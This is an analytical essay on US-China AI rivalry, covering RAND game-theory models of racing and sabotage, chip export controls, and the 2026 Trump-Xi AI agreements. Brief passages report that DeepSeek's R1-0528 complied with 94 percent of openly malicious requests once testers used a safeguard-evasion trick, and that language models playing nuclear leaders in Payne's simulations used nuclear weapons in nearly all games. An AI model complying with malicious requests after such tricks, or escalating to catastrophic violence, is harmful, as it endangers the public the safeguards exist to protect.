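Researchers at RAND have used game theory to ask when states would race or sabotage each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled two identical countries that each choose between careful and hurried development. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If either hurries, both suffer a harm, c, which stands for accidents, misuse or conflict. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hurried one. Hurrying is then tempting whatever the other side does if:

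(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 12. The results depend on the size of the shared harm:

| Shared harm, c | Both careful | One hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 each | 74 for the hurried country, 50 for the careful one | 62 each |
| 20 | 70 each | 62 for the hurried country, 38 for the careful one | 50 each |

When the harm is 8, each country does better by hurrying, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful. When the harm is 20, neither gains by hurrying alone, but each will still hurry if it expects the other to. In that case, an agreement could last as long as each country could check on the other.

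In another version, the countries collect smaller benefits each year until AGI arrives. Suppose the harm is 8, and in any year without AGI a careful country earns 1 more than it would by hurrying alone. If the countries choose one policy and stick to it, they all stay careful only while the yearly chance of AGI is below 20 percent. An agreement that looks stable when AGI seems distant could therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

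The model assumes that the two countries are equally strong and see the risks in the same way. If one country were so far ahead that hurrying barely changed who would win, both would have less reason to hurry, which supports Amodei's argument that a lead gives companies room for caution. But neither country in the model can attack the other, and a country with no hope of winning might consider an attack.

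*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) does include sabotage. In the simplest version, cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. In both RAND models, then, restraint depends on shared danger. The models clarify the incentives, but their results follow from assumed payoffs, so they cannot show how likely an attack is.

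RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as decision-makers. They learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. The players focused on learning more about AI at home and abroad, and on how the government should work with the companies. This is mildly reassuring, but players in an exercise do not face a real rival or real losses.

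In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published simulations in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models' outputs sometimes resembled power transition theory, with arguments about rising and declining states and the risks of waiting. In nearly all of the 21 games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon.

These simulations are weak evidence about how governments would act. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about Thucydides and power transitions, so output that matches the theory does not independently confirm it. The models also face none of the stakes that leaders do, such as losing cities or having to answer to generals and voters. Real leaders have gone through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, which suggests that the simulations greatly exaggerate the risk. The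 results would matter more if governments began to rely on such models for advice in a crisis.

### Preparing without having to win

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three groups. A state can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for restraint. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Retaliation is hard to threaten if nobody can prove who hacked a data center. Reassurance has to overcome the commitment problem.

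*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mainly on protection. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, and to develop defenses against whatever new weapons its rivals build with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to give American leaders as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

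Like the advocates of a lead, Frelinger and Mueller want to keep options open, but their strategy does not require the United States to be ahead. A country with several well-protected data centers can recover from sabotage whether it is nine months ahead or three months behind, and its rivals have less to gain by attacking first. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened data centers.

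Such protection conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. If both countries protected their projects, neither could easily stop the other, much as neither superpower could disarm the other in the Cold War. That would be stable if AI brought large but limited advantages. If the advantages were decisive, a well-protected American project would frighten Beijing more than a vulnerable one, and Beijing would look for other places to apply pressure, above all Taiwan. The United States therefore needs to combine resilience at home with limits on its use of AI that China can see.

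## Whether the United States would use an AI lead to supply order

Hegemonic stability theorists would judge an American lead in AI by what the United States provided to other countries. In Kindleberger's account, the leading country buys other countries' goods and lends to them during financial panics. A country that led in AI could offer comparable benefits: common safety standards, warnings about dangerous capabilities, defense against AI-enabled attacks, and dependable access to models and chips.

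### Which benefits Washington can withhold

A benefit that the leader can withhold is not a public good. As Snidal pointed out, it can serve as a threat.

| Benefit | Can the leader withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Safety standards and tests | Not once it has published them |
| Warnings about dangerous capabilities | Yes, until someone makes them public |
| Defense against AI-enabled attacks | In part. Repaired software protects every user, but the AI that finds the flaws can stay private |
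| Access to models and chips | Yes |

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a program called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the model helped fix more security flaws in Firefox that month than were fixed in all of 2025. Everyone who uses the browser benefited, including people in China. But a bank in São Paulo that was not a partner could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws.

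Hosted AI models give the United States quicker leverage than chips do, because a company can close an account in seconds, while a chip that has already been delivered keeps working for years. Models that anyone can download give the United States no such leverage. These open models are the closest thing in AI to a pure public good, and the best of them are Chinese. Because American companies keep their strongest models closed, China has supplied more of this public good than the United States has.

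It has also created a public hazard. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove any safeguards it has.

### Access rules that keep changing

Most of what the US government did about AI abroad in 2025 and 2026 concerned other countries' access to American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help groups of American companies sell other countries complete AI packages, including chips, data centers, models and applications. Meanwhile, the rules on who could buy what changed repeatedly.

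| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Biden's administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sets licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide |
| April 2025 | Trump's administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It says it will allow H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | It opens the way for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip |
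| May 2026 | It reminds sellers that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need licenses |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access to advanced chips |

The reminder in May 2026 came a year late. Quartz (2026) reports that dropping the Diffusion Rule may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. *Enforcement pause has limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the license requirement had applied to such subsidiaries since November 2023.

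The rule of November 2026 deals with companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centers abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses. These are growing markets that an export program would target.

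Customers can lose models as well as chips. Trump's June 2026 order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework could become a warning system for everyone if the government shared what it found, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims it. The government may have had good safety reasons for the withdrawal, but a foreign ministry that relied on one of those models would have lost it for almost three weeks and had no say in the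 decision.

An erratic supplier cannot ask for as much as a dependable one. Suppose access to American AI is worth 10 a year to some country, and the best alternative, a mix of Chinese models and its own data centers, is worth 6. Washington can ask for up to 4 a year in return, in money or policy concessions. If there is also a one in five chance each year of a sudden cutoff that would cause the country a loss of 15, the expected loss is 3, and Washington can ask for only 1 before the alternative becomes the better deal. Cutting off one customer therefore reduces what Washington can ask of every other customer, because they all raise their estimate of the risk.

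CFR says the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on both Washington and Beijing, but it is unsure whether they can afford to. China made a rival offer in July 2026, when it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, Asia Times (2026) reports. The United States still has considerable leverage, though. After US officials came to suspect a Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Malaysia's trade ministry promised that companies would not be able to use Malaysia to get around export controls.

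### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold talks on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They did not agree on any limits on AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

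At the welcoming ceremony, Xi said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," and added that China's national rejuvenation and making America great again could "go hand in hand" (Wang 2026, *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*). This is weak evidence that China is satisfied with the existing order, because a government that wanted to grow stronger without interference would say the same thing.

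Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the agreement in two ways, as covering "any military decisions" and as covering "major" operations. The difference matters for a ship's defenses that fire automatically at an incoming missile, because firing is a military decision but not a major operation. It is also hard to see how either country could check what the other's software does.

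The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to supplying a shared good. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Such channels have a mixed record. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

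### Whether Washington has tied its own hands

Ikenberry argues that a leading state wins consent by passing up gains, giving weaker states a voice, and making promises it cannot easily break. On AI, Washington has passed up a few gains, but it has done less to give weaker states a voice and has made almost no promises that would be hard to break.

The United States has held back in places. It sells China the H200 chip, though it could refuse. Trump also suggested that the Commerce Department may have delayed action against the Singapore company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If the agreement on military AI holds, it will restrict American forces too. But restraint in Ikenberry's sense means accepting rules that sometimes go against the leader, and a delay in enforcement is only a favor. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according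 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Other countries have had little say in American chip policy. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November measure as an interim final rule, which the government can put into force before it considers public comments. Senators have proposed laws to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Britain has more say on safety, since its AI Security Institute has tested models with CAISI.

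Washington does worst on credible promises. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would avoid trouble while both stayed in power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the current trade truce runs only to January 10, 2027. A personal understanding between two leaders has the same weakness that Ikenberry saw in the Russian tsar's diplomacy in 1815. Congress could make policy harder to reverse, but the bills Tang describes would mostly make it harder to sell chips to China, so they would make American refusals more dependable without doing the same for American supply.

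It may be too early to expect more. Officials spent more than two years preparing for the Bretton Woods conference, while the AI dialogue with China began only in September 2026. ABC News quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who sees the new working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The contacts could also be fragile. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries held AI talks that month as part of their trade consultations. A quarrel over tariffs might therefore interrupt the AI talks.

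### Whether controls slow China or antagonize it

The best evidence that chip controls work is China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if it tightened its restrictions. Executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage as a main obstacle, and one at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". These are interested parties, since the executives want to buy more chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, but Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output also show China far behind.

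The evidence from AI models is weaker. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet the gap between American and Chinese models has not grown steadily. Supporters of the controls can answer that China would otherwise have caught up. That is plausible, but nobody can test it.

Official statements are a poor measure of how dissatisfied Beijing is. Chinese officials are angry. On November 17 the commerce ministry said the new remote-access rule would "undermine market rules and the international economic and trade order" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the ministry was accusing Washington of breaking the rules, whereas Organski's dissatisfied challenger wants to change them. Within days, Xi also welcomed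 Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any other foreign leader.

China's purchases are more informative. Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If the Council on Foreign Relations is right about how much computing power H200s would add, China is giving up a lot of it by not buying them. American conditions may explain some of the reluctance. Chinese buyers have to screen their own customers so that nobody on a US blacklist can use the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026). But Beijing also seems to have concluded that it cannot rely on American supply, and the reversals of 2025 gave it good reason to.

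China is also building its own controls. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. That may be true, but the draft would also let Beijing withhold future models of the kind it now lets anyone download.

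American chip export controls probably slow Chinese AI, though nobody can measure well by how much. So far they have pushed Beijing toward self-sufficiency more than toward confrontation. That is better than a crisis, but it will put Washington at a disadvantage later, because a China that no longer needs American chips will have less to lose from a quarrel.

### What it costs to stay ahead

In October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, who earlier helped propose deterrence by sabotage, published an essay on AI and empire in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that the competition may be decided by who can afford it, not by who reaches AGI first. A Chinese translation appears in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026).

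In their account, China and the United States are building AI empires that other countries have to depend on. They compare this with nineteenth-century Britain, whose power came less from its territory than from its control of coaling stations, sea routes, telegraph cables and finance in sterling. Empires, they argue, more often exhaust themselves than fall to a challenger. A great power can manage two of technological leadership, commitments around the world and generous welfare at home, but it struggles to pay for all three.

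This resembles Gilpin's division of national income into investment, protection and consumption. The US federal budget is already under pressure. In 2024 the government spent about $881 billion on interest and about $874 billion on defense, each roughly 3 percent of national income.

Their best historical example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was so much better than earlier ships that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete on nearly equal terms. British naval spending almost doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was starting to pay old-age pensions. A new generation of AI can similarly make the leader's earlier models much less valuable.

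But Britain won its naval race with Germany. Germany shifted priority from its navy to its army in about 1912, and Britain still had the largest fleet when war began. The two world wars damaged British finances far more than building battleships did. The example suggests that a rich leading state can afford an expensive technology race, but perhaps not a war that follows it.

American AI also differs from battleships in that private investors fund most of it, so it does not yet compete directly with pensions or aircraft carriers for public money. Another difference is that AI may raise national income. If investors withdrew and Washington had to replace their money, pressure on the federal budget would grow. Programs that mostly help foreigners would then be easy to cut, because foreigners do not vote in American elections.

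### What the two countries could supply together

Even a generous leader could not supply every AI benefit alone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "best-shot" goods, for which the greatest single effort is enough, from "weakest-link" goods, for which the smallest effort sets the level for everyone. Finding a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot good, because if one American model finds the flaw and the developer fixes it, everyone who updates the software is safer.

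Keeping AI from helping terrorists make a biological weapon is a weakest-link good. Suppose American models refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests and an equally capable Chinese model refuses 10 percent. A terrorist would use the Chinese model, so raising the American figure to 99.9 percent would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. A large American lead would help for a while, because only American models would have the most dangerous capabilities. Once Chinese models caught up, protection would depend on Chinese safeguards, and the United States would need China's help, or at least its consent.

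The two countries are well placed to be the kind of small group that can share leadership. CFR reports that in May 2025 they together had about 90 percent of the world's computing power in AI clusters, so neither could leave the job to a third country. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest restricting models that pass a danger threshold in cyberattack or biological design and setting conditions for their release, though they accept that monitoring would be difficult. Bessent has promised a more modest start, an exchange of testing methods, which has a good chance of working because a government can explain how it tests a model without revealing what the model can do.

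Cooperation on cyber defense will be harder. If an American model finds a flaw in software that hospitals in both countries use, Washington can report it and make both safer, or keep it secret and use it to spy. A lead in AI would let the United States find and report more of these flaws, but it would also give up more chances to spy by reporting them, so it would be less willing to do so.

The timing of the US-China talks on AI fits RAND's game-theory models better than it fits the explanations of either government's supporters, who think the other side agreed to talks out of weakness. In RAND's models, even evenly matched countries hold back if the shared danger is large enough. Anthropic argues that the prospects for productive talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, while Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say Washington wanted talks because it feared China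 was gaining the upper hand. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks survived July, when Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap, and continued into November, when American models were probably pulling ahead again.
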